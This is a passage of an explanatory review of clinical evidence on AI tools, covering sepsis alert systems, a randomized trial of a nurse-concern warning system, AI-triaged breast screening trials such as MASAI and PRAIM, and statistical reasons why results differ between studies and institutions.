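In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) cite 16.7% rather than 38%, counting only patients who were not already on antibiotics. They have developed a competing system, but their figure covers the patients for whom an alarm would be most useful.

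### Why fast responses can look better than they are

The mortality result compares two groups of patients who all had an alert, but the groups may have differed in other ways that affect survival. Suppose, as an invented example, that confirming an alert quickly has no effect on survival. Of 2,000 patients, half have obvious sepsis and a 10% risk of death, and half have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk. If clinicians quickly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the confusing ones, about 13.3% of the quickly confirmed patients would die, compared with 17.5% of the others.

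| | Confirmed quickly | Not confirmed quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious cases | 800 patients, 80 deaths | 200 patients, 20 deaths |
| Confusing cases | 400 patients, 80 deaths | 600 patients, 120 deaths |
| Mortality | 13.3% | 17.5% |

Mortality appears 4.2 points lower with a quick response, even though speed made no difference. Researchers can correct for this if the records show which cases were confusing, but the records often don't. Staffing could have a similar effect. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that an overwhelmed team may be slow to answer alerts and slow with everything else.

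The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because clinicians may go first to the patients who look closest to death. Roy Adams, who led the study, told Freethink that the team had controlled for as many factors as possible, and that conditions such as workload had little effect on how clinicians responded. Faster responses could also plausibly have saved lives. According to the American Medical Association's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, patients whose alerts were confirmed within three hours had antibiotics ordered nearly two hours sooner.

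Every patient in the analysis had an alert, so the study estimates the benefit of answering one quickly. Even with perfect adjustment, it could not show how many lives TREWS saved. The system's benefit could be much smaller if clinicians would have noticed many of the same patients without it.

### Fewer deaths than forecast in San Diego

A before-and-after study avoids this problem by comparing all sepsis patients, whether or not anyone answered the alarm. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) used this design to evaluate COMPOSER, a model that UC San Diego introduced in two emergency departments in December 2022. Over the next five months, 9.5% of sepsis patients died. A statistical forecast based on earlier data was 11.4% without COMPOSER, so mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than forecast (0.3 to 3.5),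 or 22 fewer deaths.

More than half of that difference comes from the forecast. Mortality before COMPOSER was 10.3%, so the observed drop was only 0.8 points, which is small enough to be due to chance. The forecast was that mortality would have risen without COMPOSER, given factors such as the season and how ill patients were. That is reasonable for a period that was mostly winter, but the result depends heavily on the forecast being right.

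The mix of patients may also have changed. The departments recorded about 7.2 sepsis patients a day before COMPOSER and 7.9 afterwards. Winter infections could explain the increase. But if alarms led staff to test and treat more people with mild illness, some of those people would have been counted as sepsis patients and lowered average mortality. Average severity of illness was similar in both periods, which is some evidence against this second explanation.

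Nurses received only about 1.65 alarms each per month. In more than half of cases they said they would notify a physician immediately, and they closed only 5.9% of alarms without responding. The number of alarms is low partly because COMPOSER doesn't score every patient. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, designed it to mark a case as indeterminate when the data look unlike its training data. This should also protect somewhat against drift, because COMPOSER would raise fewer unreliable alarms for unfamiliar kinds of patients.

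Patients received antibiotics sooner when the nurse chose to notify a physician. Boussina and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation for the lower mortality, but the comparison has the same weakness as the TREWS one, since nurses would be quickest to call about obvious cases. The share of patients who received the full recommended set of early treatments was 53.4%, against a forecast of 48.4%.

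Mortality fell significantly at the hospital that serves many disadvantaged patients but not at the other site, which takes the most complex cases. The Epic model also performed worse in hospitals with more complex patients, although two sites are too few to establish a pattern. Both departments adopted COMPOSER, so the study had no comparison group from the same months.

### An LLM for the doubtful cases

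The same university has since added an LLM to COMPOSER. A clearly high score still triggers the alarm. If the score falls in an uncertain middle range, the LLM searches the clinicians' notes for signs of sepsis and similar conditions, and a separate calculation ranks the possible diagnoses. In these cases, the alarm sounds only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

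Shashikumar and colleagues tested this in the two emergency departments in May and June 2024, across 754 patient encounters. The share of alarms that were true rose from 25% to 58%, while the model still caught 71% of sepsis cases. Two clinicians on the research team reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection, so some false alarms would still have been worth a doctor's visit.

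The 58% is not directly comparable with the figures for Epic's model, because 18% of the patients in this sample had sepsis, compared with 2% to 6% in the Epic study. The comparison with COMPOSER alone is fairer because it uses the same patients. The study did not measure whether patients did better.

This system follows a fixed path and uses the LLM only to extract information, so it is not an agent. That limited role seems sensible for Mixtral 8x7B, which caught only 34% of sepsis cases when the researchers asked it to identify them from the notes alone. A newer model might do considerably better.

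### Nurses' concern as a warning sign

The best evidence that monitoring can save lives comes from a randomized trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System, published in April 2025. CONCERN detects signs in the record that nurses are worried about a patient. As UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* explains, a worried nurse may take vital signs more often than usual, check on the patient in the middle of the night or give more as-needed medicines. The model turns these patterns into an hourly risk rating of green, yellow or red. Clinicians can click on the rating for more information, but it doesn't interrupt their work.

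Epic's first model also learned from clinicians' behavior, which was a weakness because it alerted people to suspicions they already had. CONCERN instead alerts other clinicians to one person's concern. For example, a nurse may have noticed that a patient looks paler than yesterday, while the responsible physician hasn't read the nurse's notes.

The trial assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems to use CONCERN or continue with usual care. Liu reports in a JournalFeed summary that it covered 60,893 hospital encounters and that the risk of death at any given moment in hospital was 35.6% lower with CONCERN. This is a relative reduction, so if 20 in 1,000 patients would otherwise have died, it would save about 7 of them. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* adds that average stays were more than half a day shorter and the risk of sepsis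 was 7.5% lower.

The trial randomized whole units, so its result doesn't depend on who answered a warning quickly. But the effect is very large for a colored display, and other hospitals should try to reproduce it before counting on a benefit of that size.

It is less clear what staff did differently, because they did not have to record a response and there is no equivalent of the 89% for TREWS. Patients monitored with CONCERN were about 25% more likely to move to intensive care. However, the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had listed unanticipated transfers to intensive care among the outcomes it aimed to reduce. Since fewer of them died, the most likely interpretation is that staff moved patients earlier, while there was still time to help them. A hospital with no spare intensive care beds might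 not be able to do the same.

CONCERN may also be hard to transfer because it depends on how nurses keep records. Kelly Gleason, a nurse researcher interviewed by UCSF CODEX, notes that charting habits differ between hospitals, units and even nurses on the same unit. On a hectic shift, nurses may take vital signs on time but enter them much later, which could delay the warning when staff are most stretched. The warnings could also become less reliable if nurses began to check less often on patients marked green, because the model would then have less evidence of concern and might keep those patients green as they got worse.

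## Breast screening where AI decides how many radiologists read a scan

With CONCERN, staff decide how closely to watch each patient. In breast screening, an AI's risk score has determined whether one radiologist or two read a woman's mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts). The Swedish MASAI trial tested this on about 106,000 women and is the largest randomized trial so far of changing the amount of human checking. Its AI scores images and is not an agent.

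### One reader or two

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. They can discuss doubtful cases at a consensus meeting, and if they suspect cancer, the clinic recalls the woman for more tests. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is about one more cancer found for every 2,300 extra readings, and many countries are short of breast radiologists to do them.

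MASAI enrolled women at four sites in Sweden's national screening program from April 2021 to December 2022. Software randomized each scan after the radiographer took it, so the appointment was the same for everyone. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with a score of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

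Radiologists in the AI group could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they also saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas, but only after first looking at the scan without them. Their instructions were to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false positive. A radiologist always made the final decision.

Lång and colleagues hoped to benefit from automation bias, which is normally a danger. They expected a high score to make readers more alert and a low score to make them less likely to recall a healthy woman.

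### Three rounds of results

The trial reported its results in 2023, 2025 and 2026.

| Published | Measure | AI group | Double reading | AI compared with double reading (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Cancers found, first 80,020 women | 244 | 203 | Ratio 1.2 (1.0 to 1.5) |
| 2025 | Cancers found, all women | 338 | 262 | Ratio 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| 2025 | Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 | Ratio 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
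| 2025 | Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |
| 2026 | Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | Ratio 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
| 2026 | Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | 6.7 points higher |
| 2026 | Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | No difference |

The 2023 analysis was a safety check. The researchers could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had been as low as 3 per 1,000 women, but it was 6.1, compared with 5.1 under double reading. The AI gave a score of 10 to only 7% of scans, which contained 208 of the 244 cancers found in the AI group. About three quarters of scans scored 1 to 7, and radiologists found six cancers among them, or one in every 5,000 scans.

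*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with all the women included, screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the other group. Of these, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers would never cause harm, so finding more of them can lead to unnecessary treatment, a problem known as overdiagnosis. The AI group had no more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers than the other group, which is somewhat reassuring.

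### Why interval cancers are the stronger test

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. Any harm from removing a reader should appear in the interval cancer rate, because if the only radiologist to read a scan overlooks a tumor, the woman may find a lump a year later. The detection rate doesn't count missed tumors, and a higher rate can include cancers that would never have caused harm.

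MASAI mainly tested whether AI-supported reading was non-inferior to double reading, meaning not worse by more than a preset margin. The researchers weighed missed cancers against workload and set the margin at 20% more interval cancers. At the comparison group's rate of 1.76 per 1,000, that would be one extra interval cancer for about every 2,800 women screened. A different team could reasonably have chosen a stricter limit.

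In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found a ratio of 0.88, with an upper limit of 1.18, so the AI approach narrowly passed. By a standard approximation, about two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit past the 1.20 threshold.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases" and a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than 2 cm (38 against 48), but the trial reported these differences only descriptively.

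The rise in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks because most of it comes from the additional cancers found at screening, not from fewer cancers appearing afterwards. With interval cancers counted as the missed cases, sensitivity was 80.5% (338 of 420) in the AI group and 73.8% (262 of 355) in the other. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group (93 instead of 82), its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

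Those 76 additional cancers came with only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance affects both numbers, but many of the 76 would probably have been found at a later screening round or not at all. Finding a dangerous cancer two years early could save a life. The next rounds should help show how many were dangerous, because finding cancers early should leave fewer to be found later.

The trial also tested single reading, the scores, the marks and the instruction to recall the top 1% together, so the effect of single reading cannot be separated from that of the others. It took place at one reading center, with one AI system and one type of mammography machine. Nearly all of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. Lång and colleagues warn that readers might rely too much on the AI once they believe it is safe.

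### Free choice in Germany

Germany's PRAIM study is larger but not randomized. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compares 260,739 women screened with AI to 201,079 screened without it, across 12 sites. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the AI. Two radiologists still read every scan. The AI tagged the least suspicious scans, a little over half of the total, as normal. If a radiologist cleared a scan that the AI rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again.

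Radiologists could see whether a scan was tagged normal before choosing to read it in the AI viewer or their usual software. Some read the scans tagged normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a useful zoom function for part of the study. A scan was assigned to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the AI viewer, so that group included a disproportionate number of healthy women.

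An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the AI has no effect on detection, and radiologists use it for 80% of tagged scans and 20% of the others:

| | Read with AI | Read without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 8,000 scans, 8 cancers | 2,000 scans, 2 cancers |
| Not tagged normal | 2,000 scans, 24 cancers | 8,000 scans, 96 cancers |
| Cancers per 1,000, raw | 3.2 | 9.8 |
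| Cancers per 1,000, weighted | 6.5 | 6.5 |

In the raw figures, the AI appears to miss two thirds of the cancers. Eisemann and colleagues learned of the habit from radiologists during the study and replaced their planned analysis with one that corrects for it. They estimated the probability p that each scan would be read with AI, based on which radiologists read it and whether it had a normal tag. A scan read with AI gets a weight of 1 − p, and a scan read without AI gets a weight of p. This method, called overlap weighting, gives the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI. In the example, it makes the two groups equal.

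In the real data, weighting changed the detection rate from 6.4 to 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and from 6.0 to 5.7 without it, so the weighted rate was 17.6% higher with AI (5.7% to 30.8%). The raw recall rate was also higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4), but the weighted recall rate was slightly lower (37.4 against 38.3). The normal tags cannot explain the high raw recall rate, since healthier women should need fewer recalls. More likely, the teams that used the AI most also recalled more women. Differences between clinics seem to have distorted the raw result in Nairobi in a similar way.

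Weighting can correct only for what the researchers recorded. A radiologist might have switched viewers because an untagged scan looked difficult, which the tag would not capture. The team also ran a placebo analysis, in which the AI should have had no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. The interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias of several points remains possible.

Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts about scans they had just cleared and changed their assessment in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues count all 204 as cancers that radiologists would otherwise have missed, although the other reader might have caught some. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in the AI group among scans the AI had tagged normal.

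About 60% of the additional cancers, which amounted to one per 1,000 women, were in situ. The 7.8% rise in invasive cancers detected could be due to chance, and the study had no results on interval cancers when it was published. PRAIM supports MASAI's finding that AI raises detection, and does so across many sites and machines, but it provides no evidence on whether using fewer readers is safe.

### Results from other countries in 2026

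A Spanish study removed more human reading than MASAI did. Radiologists read only about a third of the scans and left the low-risk ones to the AI, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, according to the study's abstract on cancer.fr. Recalls rose by 14.8% (9.0% to 20.6%) and did not meet the non-inferiority criterion. In MASAI's 2023 data, leaving scans with scores of 1 to 7 unread would have saved about two thirds of the AI group's remaining readings but would have missed six of the 244 cancers.

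In Scotland, de Vries, Lip and colleagues instead used AI to add a check, flagging scans that two readers had already cleared (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, 2026). Radiologists reviewed 1,345 of these scans, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine reading. The paper's estimate that AI could also cut workload by up to 31% comes from simulations that assume radiologists would read just as well under the new arrangement.

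*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) tested AI as a replacement for the second reader, using past scans from 50,000 women in Britain's public screening service. After radiologists had settled the disagreements, accuracy was non-inferior to that of two human readers. But Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* reports that a third expert had to settle more cases than when both readers were human. This extra work uses up some of the time saved.

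Pooled results show a smaller gain in cancer detection than MASAI's. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies with 1.03 million screens and found almost identical detection with and without AI (ratio 1.01, 0.96 to 1.07). Some of these studies were retrospective, which may explain part of the gap. If only the AI flags an old scan, nobody recalled the woman at the time, so researchers often cannot tell whether she had a cancer that the AI would have found early.

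Software updates add another uncertainty, because a new version can improve on the cancers radiologists already find without improving on the ones they miss. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, compared the Transpara version used in MASAI with a newer one. The share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5% with the newer version, but the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%.

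Larger trials are under way. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes one that is enrolling 700,000 women at 30 sites, and ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* mentions others in Norway and Australia.

### Radiologists who gain and radiologists who lose

When two radiologists read each scan, one radiologist's weakness matters less because a colleague also reads it. In MASAI's AI group, a single radiologist read the scans of 92% of women, so it matters whether AI helps every radiologist.

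AI assistance apparently doesn't help every radiologist. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without AI. On a scale from 0 to 100, AI reduced one radiologist's average error by 1.4 points and increased another's by 1.3. Without AI, average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Some of the variation in AI's effect is noise, because each radiologist read only 60 cases. After adjustment for this, AI still reduced error by an average of 0.47 points for the half who benefited most and increased it by 0.36 for the other half.

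Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. Neither did skill without AI, once Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on separate cases. When both were measured on the same cases, weaker radiologists seemed to benefit more, because someone who does badly partly through bad luck will tend to improve anyway. The accuracy of the AI's predictions mattered more, and wrong predictions made radiologists perform worse.

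In the mammography experiment with 27 radiologists, experience partly protected readers against wrong AI suggestions. This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' result, because they measured the combined effect of right and wrong predictions. Experience can also affect final accuracy without predicting how much a reader gains from AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* found that juniors using AI were less accurate than seniors using it, after adjustment for the type of scan.

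MASAI allowed only radiologists with more than two years' experience to read alone. If the chest X-ray results apply to mammograms, that rule may not identify the radiologists who work well with AI. Checking each radiologist's record is also slow, because at MASAI's rates, someone who reads 5,000 scans a year would see about 40 women with cancer, including those diagnosed later. A sensitivity estimate from 40 cases has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

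### What makes screening easier to study

MASAI recruited 106,000 women in 20 months with just 16 radiologists. It needed that many women because interval cancers are rare, with only 175 among all the participants. It didn't need the hundreds of clinicians that a larger version of the Nairobi trial would need, because software could randomize individual scans and the same radiologists read for both groups.

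The question in breast screening is also narrow and has a fairly clear answer. A radiologist decides whether to recall the woman, a biopsy can confirm cancer, and follow-up reveals many of the cancers that screening missed. In the Boston study of AMIE, by contrast, about half of the final diagnoses rested on a clinician's judgment, and many missed diagnoses in primary care leave no record. *Augmentation or erosion?* therefore treats image-reading tasks separately from open-ended diagnosis, and finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy.

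A mammogram is also complete before the AI scores it, and the radiologist can look at the same image. When an AI agent interviews a patient, a low-risk score could mean that the agent never asked about a dangerous symptom.

Using a score to set how much review a case receives works only if the score separates low-risk cases from high-risk ones. Transpara's score did, with about one cancer detected per 14 scans scored 10 and one per 5,000 scans scored 1 to 7. In Boston, AMIE's stated confidence did not predict whether its leading diagnosis was right.

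## Why results differ between studies and institutions

Studies of AI in diagnosis and monitoring have found very different results. The risk of death was about a third lower on some hospital wards, while there was no clear change in recovery at clinics in Nairobi. Some of these differences come from what researchers measured and how, and others from the patients, staff and software at each site and what happens there after an alert. A hospital that wants to adopt a tool should try to work out which kind of difference explains a result, because one that depended on a study's design won't reappear on its wards.

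### Seven cases side by side

The table gives one main result from each of the seven bodies of evidence.

| Case | AI's task | Overseer | Design | Yardstick | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nairobi clinics | Comments on notes | Clinical officer | Randomized trial in live care, 9,691 patients | Treatment failure within 14 days | Odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Kano clinics | Comments on care plans | Health worker | Same worker before and after advice, 450 patients | Plans with an error, as judged by the treating physician | 0.9 points fewer, possibly by chance |
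| AMIE in Boston | Interviews patients | Physician watching live | 100 chats, no comparison group | Safety stops; final diagnosis in AMIE's list | No stops; 90% |
| MIRA | Manages a simulated emergency visit | None | Past records, 311 cases | Hospital's recorded diagnosis | 87.8%, against 78.1% for board-certified physicians |
| Vignettes, Everett and colleagues | Suggests diagnoses and next steps | Physician who gives the final answer | Randomized experiment, 70 physicians | Score from blinded experts | 82% to 85% with AI, 75% without |
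| CONCERN on hospital wards | Rates the risk of decline | Nurses and physicians | Randomized trial, 74 units | Death in hospital | Risk 35.6% lower |
| MASAI breast screening | Scores scans to set the number of readers | One or two radiologists | Randomized trial, about 106,000 women | Interval cancers | Ratio 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18), non-inferior |

Each row uses a different measure, so readers can't rank the tools by their results. Only the Nairobi, hospital ward and breast screening trials measured what happened to patients, and of these only the ward trial found a clear improvement.

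### Causes that lie in the study

Most studies of LLMs in medicine don't use data from real patients. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to help sort 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,857 used simulated scenarios, 1,704 used exam-style tasks and 1,048 used data from real patients. Only 19 of the studies with real patient data were prospective randomized trials, or about one in 240 of all the studies. A tool can do well on simulated cases without being tested against much of what may limit its value in a clinic, such as queues, drug shortages and patients who decline treatment.

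The higher the comparison group scores without AI, the less room there is for a gain. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial of 68 students in which those with an LLM ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. On one case, a rare disease that inflames the blood vessels, 85% of the students with the LLM were right and none of the others were. Physicians in the 2024 ChatGPT trial already scored about 74% without AI, and the LLM added only 2 percentage points.

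Penda's clinics in Nairobi also already had high standards of care. Korom and colleagues report that an earlier system of fixed reminders and other quality work had raised adherence to guidelines from 40%, the national baseline, to over 90% within a year. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* suggests that the AI tool therefore had less to improve, and might help more in clinics with fewer resources. This is plausible, but such clinics may also lack the tests, medicines and managers that staff need to act on good advice.

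The choice of judge can change a result even when the care stays the same. In Kano, academic reviewers saw a clear improvement in 59 patients' plans, but the physicians who had treated those patients did not. In the Penda rollout, physicians' ratings showed 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, AI Consult, while ratings by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, showed 22% fewer. AI Consult runs on another OpenAI model, and a judge from the same family may favor the kind of note that AI Consult's advice produces.

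In an early safety check, Penda's own quality team scored the advice in 99 randomly selected visits from the button version of AI Consult and rated none of it harmful. A panel of Kenyan physicians later reviewed the same version and found actively harmful advice in 7.8% of visits. At that rate, the quality team should have found about eight cases, and the probability of finding none by chance is below 1 in 1,000. The panel reviewed only the longest type of answer, which may have contained more mistakes, so the difference in judges may not explain the whole gap.

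A sponsor's influence is harder to isolate, because sponsored studies often differ from independent ones in other ways. Independent researchers found Epic's first sepsis model much less accurate than the company had reported, but their results for the second version supported the company's figures. In Nairobi, a study funded by OpenAI and a trial funded by the Gates Foundation both found that notes improved. Sponsors may have the most influence before data collection, when researchers decide which cases to use and whether physicians can consult reference works.

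Published results from small studies can overstate how much an AI tool helps. Suppose a tool raises diagnostic accuracy from 70% to 75%, and many teams test it with 100 cases in each group. A study of that size needs a difference of about 12 points to reach statistical significance. If journals publish mainly significant results, most published estimates will be more than twice the true gain.

### From a corrected error to a healthier patient

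The same tool can look impressive or useless depending on whether a study measures a process outcome or a patient outcome. In a hypothetical clinic, errors occur in 30% of visits, and the AI flags 60% of them. Clinicians act on half of these flags, and acting changes the patient's outcome 2% of the time. For simplicity, this example assumes that acting on a flag always removes the error and that false alarms do no harm.

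In 1,000 visits, 300 contain an error. The AI flags 180 of these and clinicians correct 90, so 210 visits still contain an error. Errors have fallen by 30% in relative terms, but only 1.8 patients benefit (2% of 90). The share of flags that clinicians act on, or follow-through, changes both results:

| Follow-through | Errors corrected per 1,000 visits | Relative fall in errors | Patients who benefit per 1,000 |
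|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36 | 12% | 0.7 |
| 50% | 90 | 30% | 1.8 |
| 80% | 144 | 48% | 2.9 |

Three clinics using the same software on the same patients could report that it cut errors by 12%, 30% and 48%. Even in the best of them, fewer than 3 patients in 1,000 would be better off.

Detecting a change in treatment failures also takes a much larger study than detecting a change in errors. With the sample size formula and the design effect of 1.5 from the Nairobi trial, researchers would need about 1,100 visits to detect the fall in errors from 30% to 21%. They would need about 270,000 patients to detect 1.8 fewer treatment failures per 1,000, assuming 2% of patients would otherwise have one.

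The numbers in this example are invented, but those for the early steps are fairly close to Penda's. Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14, compared with one error for every 11 visits in the example. The later trial's results are compatible with a benefit as small as 1.8 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. Studies of the same tool can therefore correctly find both better notes and no clear change in recovery.

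How often acting on a flag changes a patient's outcome depends heavily on the setting. Most people who visit a primary care clinic will recover even after a mistake, but a hospital patient can die within hours if staff miss a decline. If acting on a flag changed the outcome 20% of the time instead of 2%, 18 patients in 1,000 would benefit. This may help explain why hospital monitoring shows the clearest benefit to patients, although the CONCERN result still needs to be confirmed elsewhere.

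### Causes that lie in the institution

Institutions can influence most links in this chain. The table lists the main causes, with an example of each and what researchers have measured.

| Cause | Example | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Patient mix | Epic's first sepsis model did worse at hospitals with sicker patients | Accuracy at nine hospitals |
| Alert threshold | To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37 | Accuracy at four health systems |
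| Model version | At Michigan, the AUROC was 0.63 for Epic's first model and 0.82 for its second | Accuracy, in studies from different years |
| Follow-through | Clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts, while staff at another health system acknowledged 13% of alerts from a different model | Responses, but to different tools |
| Coaching | The share of visits that Penda's officers left in red fell from between 35% and 40% to 20% | Change over time in one network |
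| Record system | In Boston, staff had to email AMIE's transcripts, and clinicians reported no chance to read them in 16 of 60 visits | Access to transcripts, not the effect on care |
| Staff training | Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more often than inexperienced ones | Individuals in an experiment, not institutions |
| Staffing | An overwhelmed team may answer alarms late | Little effect of workload on responses to TREWS |

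The causes also affect one another. Suppose the invented clinic lowers its alert threshold, so that the AI flags 80% of errors instead of 60%. The extra alarms annoy the staff, and follow-through drops from 50% to 30%. Errors now fall by 24% instead of 30%, even though the AI detects more of them. Patient mix can have a similar effect, because a larger share of a model's alarms are false where the condition is rare.

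Results can also differ because hospitals display the same model's advice differently. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, advice from one model clearly raised accuracy only when it came with step-by-step reasoning, though the model's own answers were also better in that format.

Citations may also affect how well physicians oversee a model. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 70.8% of cases correctly alone and 82.6% with an LLM. When the LLM's answer came with a source that supported it, physicians adopted 77% of correct recommendations, compared with 34% otherwise, but resisted only 35% of incorrect ones, compared with 92% otherwise. The physicians rated whether a source supported the answer, so those who had already accepted an answer may have judged its source generously. If the citations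 did cause the difference, a hospital that added them would gain most where the model is usually right.

### How much variation between institutions researchers have measured

Researchers have measured differences in accuracy between institutions fairly well, at least for sepsis models. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review that found that the performance of Epic's sepsis model varied markedly between hospitals. The paper itself covers 25 earlier reviews of how AI performs and how hospitals monitor it after development. These contain many recommendations for monitoring but little mature evidence from systems in routine use.

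The idea that a tool's effect on care differs between institutions is mostly an inference. A tool can reasonably be expected to help less where staff ignore its alerts, but none of the seven cases compares one tool's effect on patients across enough separate institutions to show how much it varies. In the COMPOSER study, mortality fell significantly at one San Diego hospital but not at the other. This doesn't show that the effects differed, because when estimates are uncertain, one can be statistically significant and the other not, even if the true effects are identical.

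Hospitals' own monitoring figures can't easily fill this gap. As Poursoltan and colleagues point out, alerts that prevent harm also lower a model's measured accuracy, so a hospital that reports lower accuracy than another may be responding better to alerts.

The Nairobi trial measured how much the effect on patients varied across Penda's 16 clinics and found little variation. The estimated standard deviation of the clinics' true effects (τ) was 0.22 on the log odds ratio scale. With an average odds ratio of 0.76, this implies that about 95% of clinics would have a true odds ratio between 0.49 and 1.17.

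The estimate of τ is very imprecise because the trial recorded only 196 treatment failures, about 12 per clinic. Its 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.67. At the lower end, the tool would have almost the same effect at every clinic. At the upper end, the clinics' odds ratios would range from about 0.20 to 2.8, so the tool would greatly reduce failures at some clinics and increase them at others. The trial found no strong sign of variation between clinics, but it could easily have missed substantial variation.

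Penda's clinics also share most of the things that differ between institutions, including their owner, record system, alert settings and model, and their officers have similar training. Even a precise finding of low variation among them would therefore be little help in predicting results at a public clinic in rural Kenya or a hospital in Boston. It would suggest that a clinic's neighborhood matters less than how the network runs its clinics.

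### What pooled results can predict

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average effect. Its confidence interval shows how precise that average is, but a hospital also needs to know how far its own result might be from the average. A prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect in a new, similar setting would probably fall. When effects vary widely, the average can be clearly positive while the prediction interval includes harmful effects.

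*AI Consilium* (2026), which tests LLMs on second opinions for complex patients, summarizes a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues of clinicians working with LLMs, along with another meta-analysis from that year. Clinicians with an LLM did better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the effect varied with the model, the study design and the type of case, and there was a substantial risk of bias, including a tendency for favorable results to be published more often. Because the studies are so mixed and possibly selective, their average is a poor predictor of the results at any one hospital.

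A larger study, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to find and analyze 420 peer-reviewed papers on people working with generative AI in all fields, not just medicine. People with AI did better than people without it by an average of 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). An average person with AI would outperform about 70% of people without it. About 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments, not chance.

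If each paper counts equally, the width of that confidence interval implies that true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.8. This gives a rough prediction interval of −1 to 2, and AI would make performance worse in roughly a quarter of new settings. The range for medicine alone may be narrower, because the papers cover very different tasks. Still, a narrow confidence interval for the average effect is little help in predicting the effect at an individual hospital.

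Some of the patterns Vaccaro and colleagues found fit the clinical evidence. People gained more from AI when the AI was better than they were, and when the two handled different parts of a task. In the experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did on average 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Comparisons between studies can't establish causes, because studies that divide the work differently also tend to differ in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples of the agents' work themselves, and the pattern of results suggests that small studies may have inflated the average gain.

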